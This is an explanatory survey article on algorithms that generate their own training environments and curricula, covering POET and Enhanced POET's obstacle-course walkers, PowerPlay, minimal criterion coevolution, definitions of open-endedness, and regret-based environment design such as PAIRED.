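# Automatic generation of training environments and curricula, from POET to generative world models

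## What does it mean for a system to generate its own training problems?

Automatic generation of training problems is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm, rather than a researcher, makes or selects the tasks an AI system trains on. The tasks can be mazes, obstacle courses, goals, opponents, game worlds or short programs. A teacher produces the tasks, and a learner trains on them. Papers also call the learner the agent, student, protagonist or solver. Some teachers are little more than a random number generator with a filter on its output, while others are trained neural networks or large language models.

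In most machine learning, people pick a problem, publish it, and spend years improving the algorithms that try to solve it. The image-recognition benchmark ImageNet appeared in 2009, and neural networks began to beat people on it in 2015. Atari games and the board game Go followed a similar course. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) asked whether a single algorithm could supply both the challenges and the solutions, and so keep going after researchers run out of problems to give it.

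### Reinforcement learning, with a walker as the example

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which the learner improves by trial and error. In the more familiar supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers attached. A reinforcement learner typically starts with no data and produces its own by acting (Jiang, 2023, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*).

Wang and colleagues used a simulated walker, a two-dimensional robot with a hull on two legs. At each moment it receives 24 numbers, of which ten are rangefinder readings of the terrain and 14 describe its body, including the angle of the hull and whether its feet touch the ground. A small neural network turns these into four numbers that drive the hips and knees. This mapping from observations to actions is the walker's policy, and training adjusts the network's weights to improve it.

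The environment is the simulated world, with its physics, its terrain and its scoring rule. One particular obstacle course, with every gap and stump in its place, is a level. One attempt at a level is an episode, which ends when the walker falls, reaches the far end or uses up its 2,000 time steps. At each step the environment gives the walker a number, the reward:

reward = 130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in hull angle) − 0.00035 × (torque applied)

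A fall gives a reward of −100 instead. The return is the total reward over an episode. (Many algorithms discount it, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that near rewards count for more than distant ones.) Wang and colleagues treat a level as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a return of at least 230, which in their experience means it walks reasonably efficiently.

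POET improves a policy by running 512 slightly altered copies of the network on a level and shifting the weights towards the alterations that earned higher returns. Other algorithms calculate the update differently, but they also need some attempts to go better than others.

### Why the choice of problems matters

If every attempt scores the same, there is nothing to learn from. The arithmetic is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm for training language models that Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, set out. The learner attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's score r_i becomes an "advantage":

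A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + δ)

Here μ is the group's average score, σ is the standard deviation, and δ is a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. Suppose the learner makes eight attempts, each scoring 1 for success or 0 for failure. If four succeed, μ and σ are both 0.5, so the successes get an advantage of about +1 and the failures about −1, and the update makes the successful behaviour more likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the computing time yields no information about how to do the task.

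The walker, by contrast, is rewarded for every bit of forward movement, so a hard level still produces a training signal, but a misleading one. Wang and colleagues trained walkers from scratch on a course with high stumps, and the best of five runs reached a return of 13.6. Walkers trained this way learned to step forward and then freeze in front of the obstacle, because standing still avoids the −100 penalty for falling. This behavior is a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score, although a large change would raise it greatly.

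A problem's difficulty also changes as the system learns. A course that challenges the walker today becomes trivial after enough training, so no fixed set of problems stays at the right level for long. Li and colleagues describe the same mismatch in language models trained on static datasets. Training becomes unstable or fails to converge when the material is too advanced, and soon stops producing gains when it is too simple.

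### Four ways to choose the problems

A fixed benchmark gives the walker the same courses throughout training. The walker stops learning once it has mastered them, and its policy may be overfitted, meaning that it works on those courses but fails on slightly different ones.

In a hand-written curriculum, a designer orders the courses from flat ground to wide gaps. Jiang acknowledges that this can speed up learning and make the policy more robust. But the designer needs a measure of difficulty. Distance to the goal may be enough for a simple navigation task. It is much less clear how to rank courses that vary in gap width, stump height and surface roughness all at once.

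Domain randomisation skips the ranking and draws levels at random from the task space (the set of all levels the generator can express), regardless of how the learner is doing. Jiang calls it a strong baseline in many cases. However, the mixture of levels reflects the quirks of the generator, and the levels the learner would learn most from may rarely appear.

An adaptive teacher adjusts the mixture of training tasks based on the learner's results. Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning, one of the methods Jiang reviews, fits a line to the recent returns on each task and samples tasks with steeper lines more often. Such methods assume that the designer already knows the target tasks. Unsupervised environment design, the approach Jiang's thesis develops, requires only a task space and aims to produce a policy that performs well throughout it. Many of its methods guide the curriculum using regret,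 the gap between the best possible return on a level and the learner's actual return. All adaptive teachers rely on a proxy for how much the learner will gain from a task. If the proxy is inaccurate, the teacher will choose less useful tasks.

### What a teacher can generate

Systems differ a good deal in how much of the problem they leave to the teacher. The table runs from least to most.

| What the teacher generates | What that would mean for the walker | Kind of system |
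|---|---|---|
| Starting states and goals | Where on the course it begins and where it must get to | Goal-proposing teachers, and "reverse curricula" that begin near the goal and work backwards |
| Level parameters | The width of gaps and the height of stumps | Unsupervised environment design, and POET, which evolves obstacle courses alongside the walkers |
| Opponents | A second walker that tries to knock it over | Self-play and other multi-agent systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo |
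| Whole simulated worlds | New terrain, objects and physics | Generative world models such as Genie, and programs that write simulators as code |
| The reward rule | What counts as walking well | Language models that write reward functions, such as Eureka |

Systems higher in the table are not necessarily better. AlphaGo beat the best human players at a game whose rules never changed. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that the fixed rules made the search manageable but also confined the results to Go. Wang and colleagues argue more strongly that no amount of competition within a fixed task will produce an AI that writes poetry or invents mathematics, so the environment has to change as well, and ultimately the reward function too. Their own system, POET, falls short of that standard because it varies the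 terrain but keeps the reward formula above as its designers wrote it.

### Where the idea came from

One early formal proposal already let the system decide what counts as success. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, observed that most of computer science concerns solving given problems, and described an algorithm that invents them. PowerPlay searches for a pair, consisting of a new task and a modification of the current solver, and accepts the first pair it finds that meets three conditions:

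1. The old solver cannot solve the new task.
2. The modified solver can.
3. The modified solver can still solve every task already in the repertoire.

Then the search starts again from the modified solver. Each task comes with its own procedure for checking whether the solver has succeeded.

Schmidhuber argues that searching for a task and a solver together may well be easier than searching for a solver alone, because the system is free to pick a simple task with an easy solution. The search favours pairs that are short to describe and quick to check. Early on, it may accept a task as trivial as copying an input to an output, but such tasks fail the first condition as the solver begins to generalise. Doing an old task in less time or with less memory also counts as a new task. Much of the computation goes into the third condition, which requires the system to show that it has forgotten nothing.

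Schmidhuber acknowledged that the search is greedy, so a long supply of easy tasks can delay the hard ones. The three conditions also don't guarantee that the invented tasks are useful to anyone, because one can always design an outside task for which the self-taught skills don't help or even slow the search down. He left open the question of when self-made tasks speed up the learning of outside ones, and called for both theory and experiments on it.

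Another line of work came from artificial life, where researchers try to reproduce in software the way biological evolution keeps inventing new things. Conventional evolutionary algorithms rank candidates by fitness and breed from the best. Under a minimal criterion, there is no ranking, and any candidate that completes some basic task can reproduce. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, found that evolution stagnated both when the criterion was extremely strict and when they relaxed it completely.

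In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) applied the idea to problems and solvers at once, evolving a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that navigate them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. The algorithm had no novelty measure or archive, yet a single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes and of successful routes through them.

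Wang and colleagues, who built on this work, identify two drawbacks. Once a network has solved a maze, nothing pushes it to solve the maze better. The algorithm also deletes any maze that is slightly too hard for all the current networks, even if a little training would have let one solve it, so complexity can rise only by drift. POET instead keeps levels that look learnable and trains on them.

Clune (2019), who also co-wrote the POET paper, makes the broadest case for the whole programme in *AI-GAs*. He contrasts two routes to general AI, by which he roughly means AI at least as smart as humans. On the "manual" route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then assemble them. He doubts that the assembly will be easy, since there may be dozens or hundreds of interacting parts. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much of the design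 as possible. He names three pillars for it: learning the network architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating effective learning environments. He considered the third the least studied and the hardest.

Clune has two main reasons for taking the second route seriously. The first is that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in the history of the field. Computer vision, for example, moved from hand-coded feature detectors to fully learned systems from about 2012. The second is that Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced human minds. This shows that the route is possible, but not that it is practical. Clune concedes that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that how to abstract from it is an open question. He thought the second route was more likely to arrive first, with high uncertainty, and wanted research on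 both.

Researchers no longer neglect the third pillar. In 2026, Li and colleagues surveyed a large literature on automatic environment synthesis for language-model agents. They divide the environments into those built from explicit rules, such as code, and those simulated by a neural network.

### What "open-ended" means

Several of these authors hope for a process that never runs out of new things to learn. The word for this is open-ended, and for a long time it had no agreed meaning. Hughes and colleagues offer a formal definition, which depends on an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as successive levels or successive policies. At time t the observer has a statistical model based on everything seen so far, and ℓ(t, T) is the error that this model makes in predicting the artifact at a later time T. Two conditions must hold on average (E stands for the expected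 value):

- Novelty: for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However far ahead the observer looks, something less predictable lies beyond.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the history makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the first condition because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then finds nothing new. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels fails the second because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

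By this definition, Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo and POET as open-ended for a human observer, along with AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. They say each has limits. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, and POET will stop producing novelty once its walkers can cross every terrain its parameters can describe. Language models and other foundation models trained on a fixed dataset do not qualify, since an observer who can model the dataset eventually has nothing left to learn from them.

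Whether any artificial system is open-ended is in dispute. Jiang, writing a year earlier, held that none had sustained an open-ended process, and gave biological evolution, technology and human culture as the apparent real examples. He also doubted that open-endedness could be defined without subjectivity, since the real numbers go on forever and few people would find that interesting. Hughes and colleagues accept the subjectivity and define open-endedness relative to an observer, so two observers who care about different features can disagree about whether the same system is open-ended. They also reject the view, which they attribute to Stepney and Hickinbotham, that quantifying open-endedness is a mistake.

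Part of the disagreement is about duration. A month of novelty is enough to satisfy the bounded version of the definition. No finite run could establish the unbounded version, because its novelty condition always depends on an artifact that the system hasn't yet produced. Even Hughes and colleagues, who argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, write that an AI that improves itself without end "remains elusive".

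## How does POET invent obstacle courses and the walkers that solve them?

POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of one obstacle course and one walker that trains only on that course. It creates new courses by randomly mutating existing ones and passing the results through a few filters, so nothing in the system plans the curriculum. Wang and colleagues start each run with a single pair, a flat course and a walker with random weights, and every later course descends from that flat one.

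POET describes each course with a short list of numbers. Stump height, gap width and step height each take two numbers, a minimum and a maximum. The number of steps in a staircase and the roughness of the ground take one each. POET also stores a random seed so that it can rebuild the same course. The reward formula and the 230-point threshold for solving a course are the same for every course.

### The loop, step by step

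On every iteration POET trains each walker a little. At fixed intervals it also breeds new courses and tries walkers on one another's courses.

1. Choose parents. A course may reproduce once its walker scores 200 or more on it, which generally means that the walker can reach the end.
2. Mutate. POET draws parents at random and makes 512 children. A mutation moves some of the parent's numbers up or down by a set step, such as 0.2 for stump height or 0.4 for gap width. Each child course starts with a copy of its parent's walker.
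3. Filter. The copied walker attempts the child course, and POET keeps the course only if the score falls between 50 and 300. This is the minimal criterion.
4. Rank by novelty. POET measures how far the child's numbers lie from those of its five nearest neighbours, among all the courses it has ever admitted, and takes the average. The most novel children go first.
5. Look for a better walker. Every walker on the list tries the child course, and the best one becomes its partner. POET then applies the 50-to-300 filter again, because a course that troubled the parent's walker may be trivial for another.
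6. Retire the oldest. When the list exceeds its capacity (20 pairs in the main 2019 runs), the oldest pairs leave it.
7. Train. Each walker takes one training step on its own course.
8. Transfer. For each course, POET tests all the other walkers, both as they are and after one training step on that course. If the best of them beats the incumbent, a copy takes the incumbent's place.

The lower bound of 50 in step 3 lets in courses that no walker can finish yet, which minimal criterion coevolution would have deleted. The 2019 paper describes step 4 inconsistently. When too many children pass the filter, the lowest-scoring ones enter first in the main text, but the pseudocode ranks them by novelty.

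The training in step 7 is the method of 512 altered copies described earlier, called evolution strategies. With θ for the walker's weights and ε_i for the i-th of the n = 512 random perturbations, the update is:

θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) × Σ E(θ + σε_i) ε_i

Here E is the score on the course, σ sets the size of the perturbations and α is the learning rate. In practice the algorithm replaces the raw scores with ranks to reduce noise. Both σ and α shrink during training, so the changes to the walker get smaller, but POET resets both values whenever a walker moves to a new course.

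### Could a simpler method solve the same courses?

To test whether POET's complexity is necessary, Wang and colleagues tried simpler methods on courses that POET had invented and solved. They first trained walkers from random weights using evolution strategies alone, with five runs per course and up to 16,000 steps per run. The best scores were 13.6 on high stumps, 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 24.0 on a steep staircase and 19.2 on a mixture of gaps and stumps. POET had scored above 230 on all five courses. One failed walker lowered a foot to the bottom of the first gap and balanced there until time ran out.

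The direct-path control is a fairer comparison because it includes a curriculum. A walker starts on flat ground and moves to a harder course each time it scores 200. With each move, every obstacle setting either stays the same or rises by one mutation step, until it reaches its value in the target course. The control received as many training steps as POET had used on the target course and its ancestors.

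The researchers graded each target course by how many of three thresholds it met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6.0 and roughness of at least 4.5. (The corresponding values in the standard "hardcore" version of the walking benchmark are 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0.) Courses that met one threshold were "challenging", those that met two were "very challenging" and those that met all three were "extremely challenging". The researchers sampled six targets from each of three POET runs and tried the control five times on each target. The control often solved the challenging courses but failed at the two higher grades, and the distance between the target and the nearest course it could solve grew with each grade.

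The "equal compute" budget covers only the branch of POET's family tree that led to the target, including the detours that transferred walkers had taken. It leaves out the many other branches that POET was training at the same time, even though nobody could have known in advance which branch would reach the target. A stricter comparison would give the control as much compute as the whole run used, about ten days on 256 processor cores, and let it try many restarts or many different curricula. But the whole run also solved many other courses, so counting all of its compute toward one target would be unfair to POET.

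### The kneeling walker

POET uses transfer to help walkers that get stuck. In the clearest example, the walker on the original flat course had learned to shuffle forward on its knees, which works on flat ground but is a local optimum. At iteration 400, the flat course produced a child course with small stumps. The child course inherited the kneeling walker, which kept stumbling. After several hundred more iterations, the walker had learned to stand up and jump over the stumps.

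At iteration 1,175 POET copied this walker back to the flat course, where it outscored the kneeling one and later developed a faster gait that used less energy. When Wang and colleagues trained the kneeling walker for 3,000 iterations without transfer, it never stood up. It scored 309 points, compared with 349 for the walker that had trained on the stumps. A designer trying to improve walking on flat ground would have had little reason to add stumps.

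To test whether transfer matters beyond this one example, the researchers repeated the experiment with three runs in which transfer was off throughout. No walker in those runs solved an extremely challenging course, whereas walkers in each of the three ordinary runs solved some. The courses created and solved without transfer also covered significantly less of the space of possible courses.

Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, later found much the same in their own variant of POET. They tested a version without transfer and a version that moved walkers at random, and stopped both early because they did so poorly. The failure of the random version suggests that the benefit depends on which walker moves where, not simply on moving walkers around.

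The large number of transfers is weaker evidence that walkers were constantly sharing skills. Each of the 2019 runs made nearly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker, and between 49% and 54% succeeded. But an incumbent's score fluctuates during training, and with 20 pairs on the list it faced up to 38 challengers at once (19 other walkers, each in two versions), so one of them could easily win during a temporary dip. The team came to suspect this too and changed the test.

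### What Enhanced POET changed

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stricter transfer test, a new measure of novelty, a more flexible terrain generator and a way to measure progress.

Under the stricter test, a challenger has to beat the incumbent's best score from its last five evaluations, both before and after one training step on the new course. POET saves computation by skipping the training step if the challenger fails the first time. The share of successful replacements fell from 50.44% to 22.31%, yet POET reached the same variety and difficulty of courses with 79.7% of the computation. The researchers write that the old rate suggests many false positives, and more than half of the earlier replacements seem to have been unnecessary. Removing the training step worked badly, however, so some transfers prove useful only after a little training.

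Original POET measures novelty by comparing courses' obstacle settings. This works only because someone chose settings that describe a course well, and someone would have to choose again for another domain. The new measure, PATA-EC ("Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization"), compares courses by how the walkers rank on each one. If the walkers rank differently on a new course than on existing ones, the new course probably requires something different of them.

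Suppose five walkers, A1 to A5, attempt a flat course and a course with stumps. A5 walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but clears the stumps. POET first clips the scores, here to between 50 and 300, because differences among walkers that fail badly, or among walkers that have mastered a course, matter little. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst walker to 0.5 for the best. The scores below are invented for illustration.

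| Walker | Score on flat course | Rank value | Score on stumps | Rank value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 340, clipped to 300 | 0.5 | 60 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A2 | 290 | 0.25 | 110 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A3 | 250 | 0 | 150 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| A4 | 180 | −0.25 | 90 | −0.25 | 0 |
| A5 | 120 | −0.5 | 240 | 0.5 | −1 |

The distance between the two courses is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two columns of rank values:

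√(1² + 0.25² + (−0.25)² + 0² + (−1)²) = √2.125 ≈ 1.46

The largest possible distance with five walkers is about 1.58, when the walkers' ranking on one course is the reverse of their ranking on the other. A slightly bumpy course that lowered every walker's score by 20 points would leave the ranking unchanged, so its distance from the flat course would be 0 and POET would not count it as new. As before, a course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours.

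The calculation doesn't refer to stumps, gaps or even walking, so the same measure could compare mazes or driving scenarios. However, ranking discards the size of score differences, so two neighbours in the ranking are equally far apart whether their scores differ by one point or a hundred. PATA-EC also needed 82.4% more training steps than the hand-designed measure to produce the same variety and difficulty on the original obstacle courses.

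### Why the original ran out of new courses

With a general measure of novelty, the researchers could drop the list of obstacle settings and let a neural network draw the terrain. They used a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, which takes a horizontal position x and returns the height of the ground at that point. The simulator queries it along the length of the course. The network begins with no hidden units and typically draws flat or sloping ground. Mutations then change its weights and add units and connections, with functions such as sines and squares to choose from. Adding a sine unit to a slope might give

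height = 0.1x + 0.5 sin(2x)

which is a hillside with regular bumps, and later mutations can put finer bumps on top of those. In theory such a network can grow to express any landscape at any resolution. It still gives only one height for each position, however, so it can't draw a tunnel, an overhang or a moving obstacle.

The remaining change is a score for the whole system. Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its performance on a target, but POET has no target. Wang and colleagues propose counting the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", or ANNECS. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when measured against every walker the run has produced so far, including retired ones, and if the system eventually solves it. The first condition excludes courses that an old walker can already handle, and the second excludes impossible ones.

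They ran both versions five times for 60,000 iterations. The counts rose at similar rates at first. The original's levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's kept climbing almost linearly, slowing slightly after 30,000. The researchers attribute the original's plateau to its terrain encoding, which offers a few regular obstacle shapes with limited variations. The 2019 paper had already warned that the system could eventually "max out" the difficulty.

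This comparison changes the novelty measure, the transfer test and the terrain encoding together, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. But separate tests on the old terrain suggest that the encoding made the difference, because the new novelty measure and transfer test changed how much computation POET needed there without widening the range of courses it could produce.

A richer encoding may not be enough, because the walkers can also limit progress. Nasir and colleagues reran Enhanced POET with its usual walker networks (two hidden layers of 40 units) and found that growth in ANNECS slowed after about 13,000 iterations. Networks half as wide did much worse. Their variant, ATEP, lets the walkers' networks gain units and connections during the run. Its best version kept increasing ANNECS at a steady rate but took about three times as long to run.

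Nasir and colleagues conclude that fixed networks eventually lack the capacity for harder courses, and the poor performance of the narrower networks supports this. But the best version of ATEP used fewer units than the fixed networks for most of the run, so size alone can't explain its advantage. ATEP also replaces evolution strategies with a different training algorithm and evaluates many more walkers, and either could account for some of the gain. The experiment used two random seeds and 20 active courses instead of the usual 40, which may partly explain why Enhanced POET slowed so much earlier than in the original study. The researchers say they used only two seeds because each run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor hours.

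### How much do the comparisons prove?

The biggest weakness in the case for POET is the choice of targets. Every target in the control experiments is a course that POET had already solved, so its success rate on them is necessarily 100%. The experiments show that POET can solve courses the controls can't, but they leave the reverse untested because nobody ran POET on targets chosen from the controls' successes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They argue that some analysis after the fact is unavoidable because an open-ended algorithm doesn't aim at a specific target, and they concede that POET isn't guaranteed to reach any particular course.

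The statistical comparison is also limited because each course POET creates is unique, leaving one POET score to compare with five control runs. The 2019 study used a single-sample t-test, which assumes that POET's results would centre on that one score. With control scores of 13.6 or 39.6 against a threshold of 230, the difference on these courses is hardly in doubt, but the test doesn't measure how often a new POET run would produce and solve courses of the same difficulty.

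The 2020 experiments are more convincing. Wang and colleagues chose their targets by rule, taking the course with the lowest initial score from the early, middle and late parts of each of five runs. They added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to the evolution strategies control and tuned PPO's settings on three of the targets. Each algorithm tried each target directly and also through a curriculum that started with flat ground and raised the terrain to its full height in steps of 2%. With five attempts per combination, there were 300 control runs. The controls could solve early targets, and PPO solved some of the middle ones. Both algorithms fell significantly short on the late targets with either approach, so the 2019 failure was not just due to the use of evolution strategies.

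POET produces a collection of specialists. When the researchers tested the walkers from the first 80 solved courses on all 80, most did badly on courses that appeared much later than their own, as one would expect. They also had limited success on earlier, often easier courses. No walker could handle most of the set. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants one robot that copes with any terrain, and later methods such as ACCEL train a single general policy instead. Nasir and colleagues report better generalisation from ATEP, whose late walkers failed on only about 10% of the other methods' most recent courses.

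*Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment* (Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette, 2021), a study from the University of Oslo, comes closer to a neutral test because it used unseen courses that didn't come from POET. The walker's body evolved along with its controller. Eight numbers set the length and width of the leg segments, and each could vary by up to 75% from the standard body. Bodies are hard to evolve because the controller adapts to the body it has. Almost any change of shape then makes the walker walk worse, so the search settles on one design too soon.

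The researchers compared POET with a permanently flat course and with a hand-made curriculum that rotated through flat ground, pits, rough terrain, stumps and stairs, getting harder as the walkers improved. They ran each method ten times with the same number of evaluations. POET kept the widest variety of bodies and found good controllers for more of them. On unseen courses, POET's walkers did better than those from the hand-made curriculum when the ground was flat or the course was close to ones they had trained on, but worse on the hardest courses.

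That result counts against any general claim that POET beats a human-designed curriculum, but the experiment was much smaller than the original study. A run took about 1,900 processor hours, compared with roughly 61,000 in the original, and Stensby and colleagues say their POET runs lacked the time to reach very difficult courses. The human-designed curriculum also kept returning to every type of obstacle, so a walker had to remain competent at all of them, whereas the direct-path control from 2019 progressed toward a single target. With limited computation, a sensible rotation of obstacles may work better than POET.

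### Beyond the walking course

Both POET papers report results from a single two-dimensional walking simulation. Wang and colleagues admit that even Enhanced POET will eventually run out of new terrain that the walker's body can physically cross. They attribute this limit to the domain and call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded", but they don't have a domain without such limits in which to test that claim.

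Other researchers have applied POET to other domains, though none without limits. One of the more thorough attempts is PINSKY, which generates levels for a simplified version of the video game Zelda. The learner must carry a key to a door (in some experiments, several doors) while monsters chase it. Dharna, Hoover and colleagues analysed eight runs in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022). They sorted the levels into "species" by features such as the number of walls and monsters and the length of the path to the key, then traced how learners had moved between levels.

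Most transfers were between similar levels. Yet in the six runs with the standard filter, 39% to 75% of the solved levels involved a transfer from a different species, and the researchers call such transfers rare but crucial. This fits the story of the kneeling walker. But the percentages come from the records of finished runs, so we can't tell from them how many of those levels would have stayed unsolved without the transfer.

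The move to a game also showed how much POET had relied on a convenient domain. The walker gets a reward for each bit of progress, and it can cross most of the courses the mutator produces. In the Zelda game, the built-in reward gave a point for each monster killed, so learners pursued monsters instead of the door until the researchers rewrote the reward. Random edits could also produce levels that no player could finish. A low score then gives the teacher very little information, because learners score badly on both impossible levels and merely difficult ones.

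PINSKY therefore replaces the 50-to-300 filter with two automatic players. It rejects a level as too easy if a player that acts at random can win, and as too hard if a planner that searches ahead through possible moves can't. In two runs without this filter, most of the levels were alike and the learners solved far fewer of them. The planner can misjudge a level because its performance varies and it has only 40 milliseconds to search for each move. It also needs a fast simulator for trying out moves, and many domains lack one.

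## How can a teacher tell a hard problem from an impossible one?

POET's score limits and PINSKY's planner both screen out impossible levels, but each depends on its domain. Regret, which guides many methods of unsupervised environment design, is a more general test. If a learner scores zero on a level where no agent could do better, its regret is zero and it has nothing to learn from that level.

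### The formal problem

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) adds a set Θ of free parameters to the usual mathematical description of an environment that the learner sees only in part. The usual description consists of the possible actions A, observations O and states S, a transition function that gives the next state, an observation function that gives what the learner sees, a reward function and a discount factor γ. In a maze, Θ might cover the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. A particular setting θ turns the underspecified environment into a level. The parameters can also change during an episode, as when a simulated wind pushes a robot with a different force at each time step.

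The teacher is then a rule

Λ: Π → Δ(Θ^T)

which takes the learner's current policy, a member of the set Π of possible policies, and returns a probability distribution over parameter settings for an episode of T steps. The learner trains on levels drawn from that distribution, its policy changes, and the teacher applies the rule again. The developer decides what can vary, but no longer has to decide how often each variation should occur.

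Decision theorists have long studied a similar problem, the "decision under ignorance", in which someone must choose an option without knowing how likely the various circumstances are. Dennis and colleagues match three ways of training to three classical rules for such decisions:

- Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats every circumstance as equally likely. Domain randomisation does the same with levels.
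- Wald's maximin rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It corresponds to worst-case training (also called minimax training), in which the teacher looks for levels where the learner's return is lowest.
- Savage's minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here the teacher looks for levels where the learner falls furthest short of what was possible.

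With U^θ(π) for the return of policy π on level θ, the last rule is:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U^θ(π′) − U^θ(π)

minimax regret policy = the π that minimises [max over θ of Regret(π, θ)]

Dennis and colleagues prove that the correspondence extends beyond these three. In a finite environment, almost any sensible ranking of policies is equivalent to ranking them by expected return under some teacher Λ. The main condition is that a policy never ranks below another if its worst outcome is better than the other's best.

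### Three levels and three teachers

Suppose the task space contains only three levels, with these invented returns:

| Level | Best possible return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Frontier | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Domain randomisation gives each level a third of the training time. A worst-case teacher picks the level where the learner's return is lowest, which is the impossible one, so the learner stops improving. A regret-maximising teacher picks the frontier level. If practice then raises the learner's return there to 0.75, the regret falls to 0.05 and the teacher moves on.

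The rules also differ on which finished policy is best. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin chooses A because its worst score is one point higher. In another example with five levels, one policy scores 75 on every level, and each of its five rivals scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the other. The Laplace rule chooses a rival because the rivals average 80, but if 75 counts as a success, only the first policy succeeds on every level. Minimax regret makes the better choice in both examples.

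Dennis and colleagues prove this under two conditions. First, every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and the reward gap between the two groups is wider than the spread within either. Second, some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Minimax regret then selects a policy that does so. The second condition is demanding because if two levels look identical to the learner but need different actions, there may be no such policy, and training for minimax regret can stagnate.

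### PAIRED: a second learner as the yardstick

In practice nobody knows the best possible return on a newly generated maze. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training a second learner, the "antagonist". Their algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three networks together:

1. The teacher builds a level.
2. The learner and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
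3. PAIRED estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the learner's average return.
4. The teacher and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, and the learner receives its negative.

The teacher's reward is the antagonist's score minus the learner's, so it gets nothing for an impossible maze, where both score zero. It gets the most for a maze that the antagonist solves quickly and the learner fails. The score for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), so an antagonist that needs a tenth of the allowed steps scores 0.91, and one that needs nine tenths scores 0.19. If the learner fails both mazes, the teacher gets a larger reward for the shorter one. Once the learner can solve the short mazes, only longer ones produce a difference in scores.

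The theorem behind PAIRED shows that the learner's policy minimises worst-case regret under two assumptions. First, the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can improve its own result by changing its strategy alone. Second, the teacher and antagonist are jointly a best response to the learner, meaning that they could not raise the regret even by changing their strategies together. The proof treats the teacher and antagonist as a single player whose gains are the learner's losses, so the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games applies.

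The second assumption rules out a kind of deadlock. If the antagonist can't handle long corridors, the teacher gains nothing by building them, because the antagonist would fail too. The antagonist then never meets long corridors, so it never learns to handle them. Neither the teacher nor the antagonist can gain by changing alone, so the deadlock is an equilibrium. For equilibria of this kind, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the learner does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is poor. The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach either kind of equilibrium, and PAIRED can be unstable in practice.

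### What PAIRED achieved in mazes and on a hopping robot

In the maze experiment, the teacher worked on a grid of 13 by 13 free tiles. It placed the learner, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks, one per step. The learner saw only a five-by-five patch of tiles. Dennis and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, then gave every trained learner ten attempts at each unseen test maze, without further training.

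| Hand-designed test maze | PAIRED | Worst-case training | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The methods differed much less on simple test levels with scattered blocks. PAIRED was also the only method whose solvable mazes kept getting longer during training. Dennis and colleagues' nearest approximation to POET, a population version of worst-case training, did about as well as random levels on this measure.

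However, the comparison with domain randomisation was uneven, because its mazes could have only 25 blocks while PAIRED's teacher could use 50. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gave both methods 50 blocks and found that PAIRED did worse than random levels, because random mazes with that many blocks have enough structure to teach good navigation. The original results therefore support using regret instead of worst-case training, but they don't show that PAIRED beats a well-chosen random generator.

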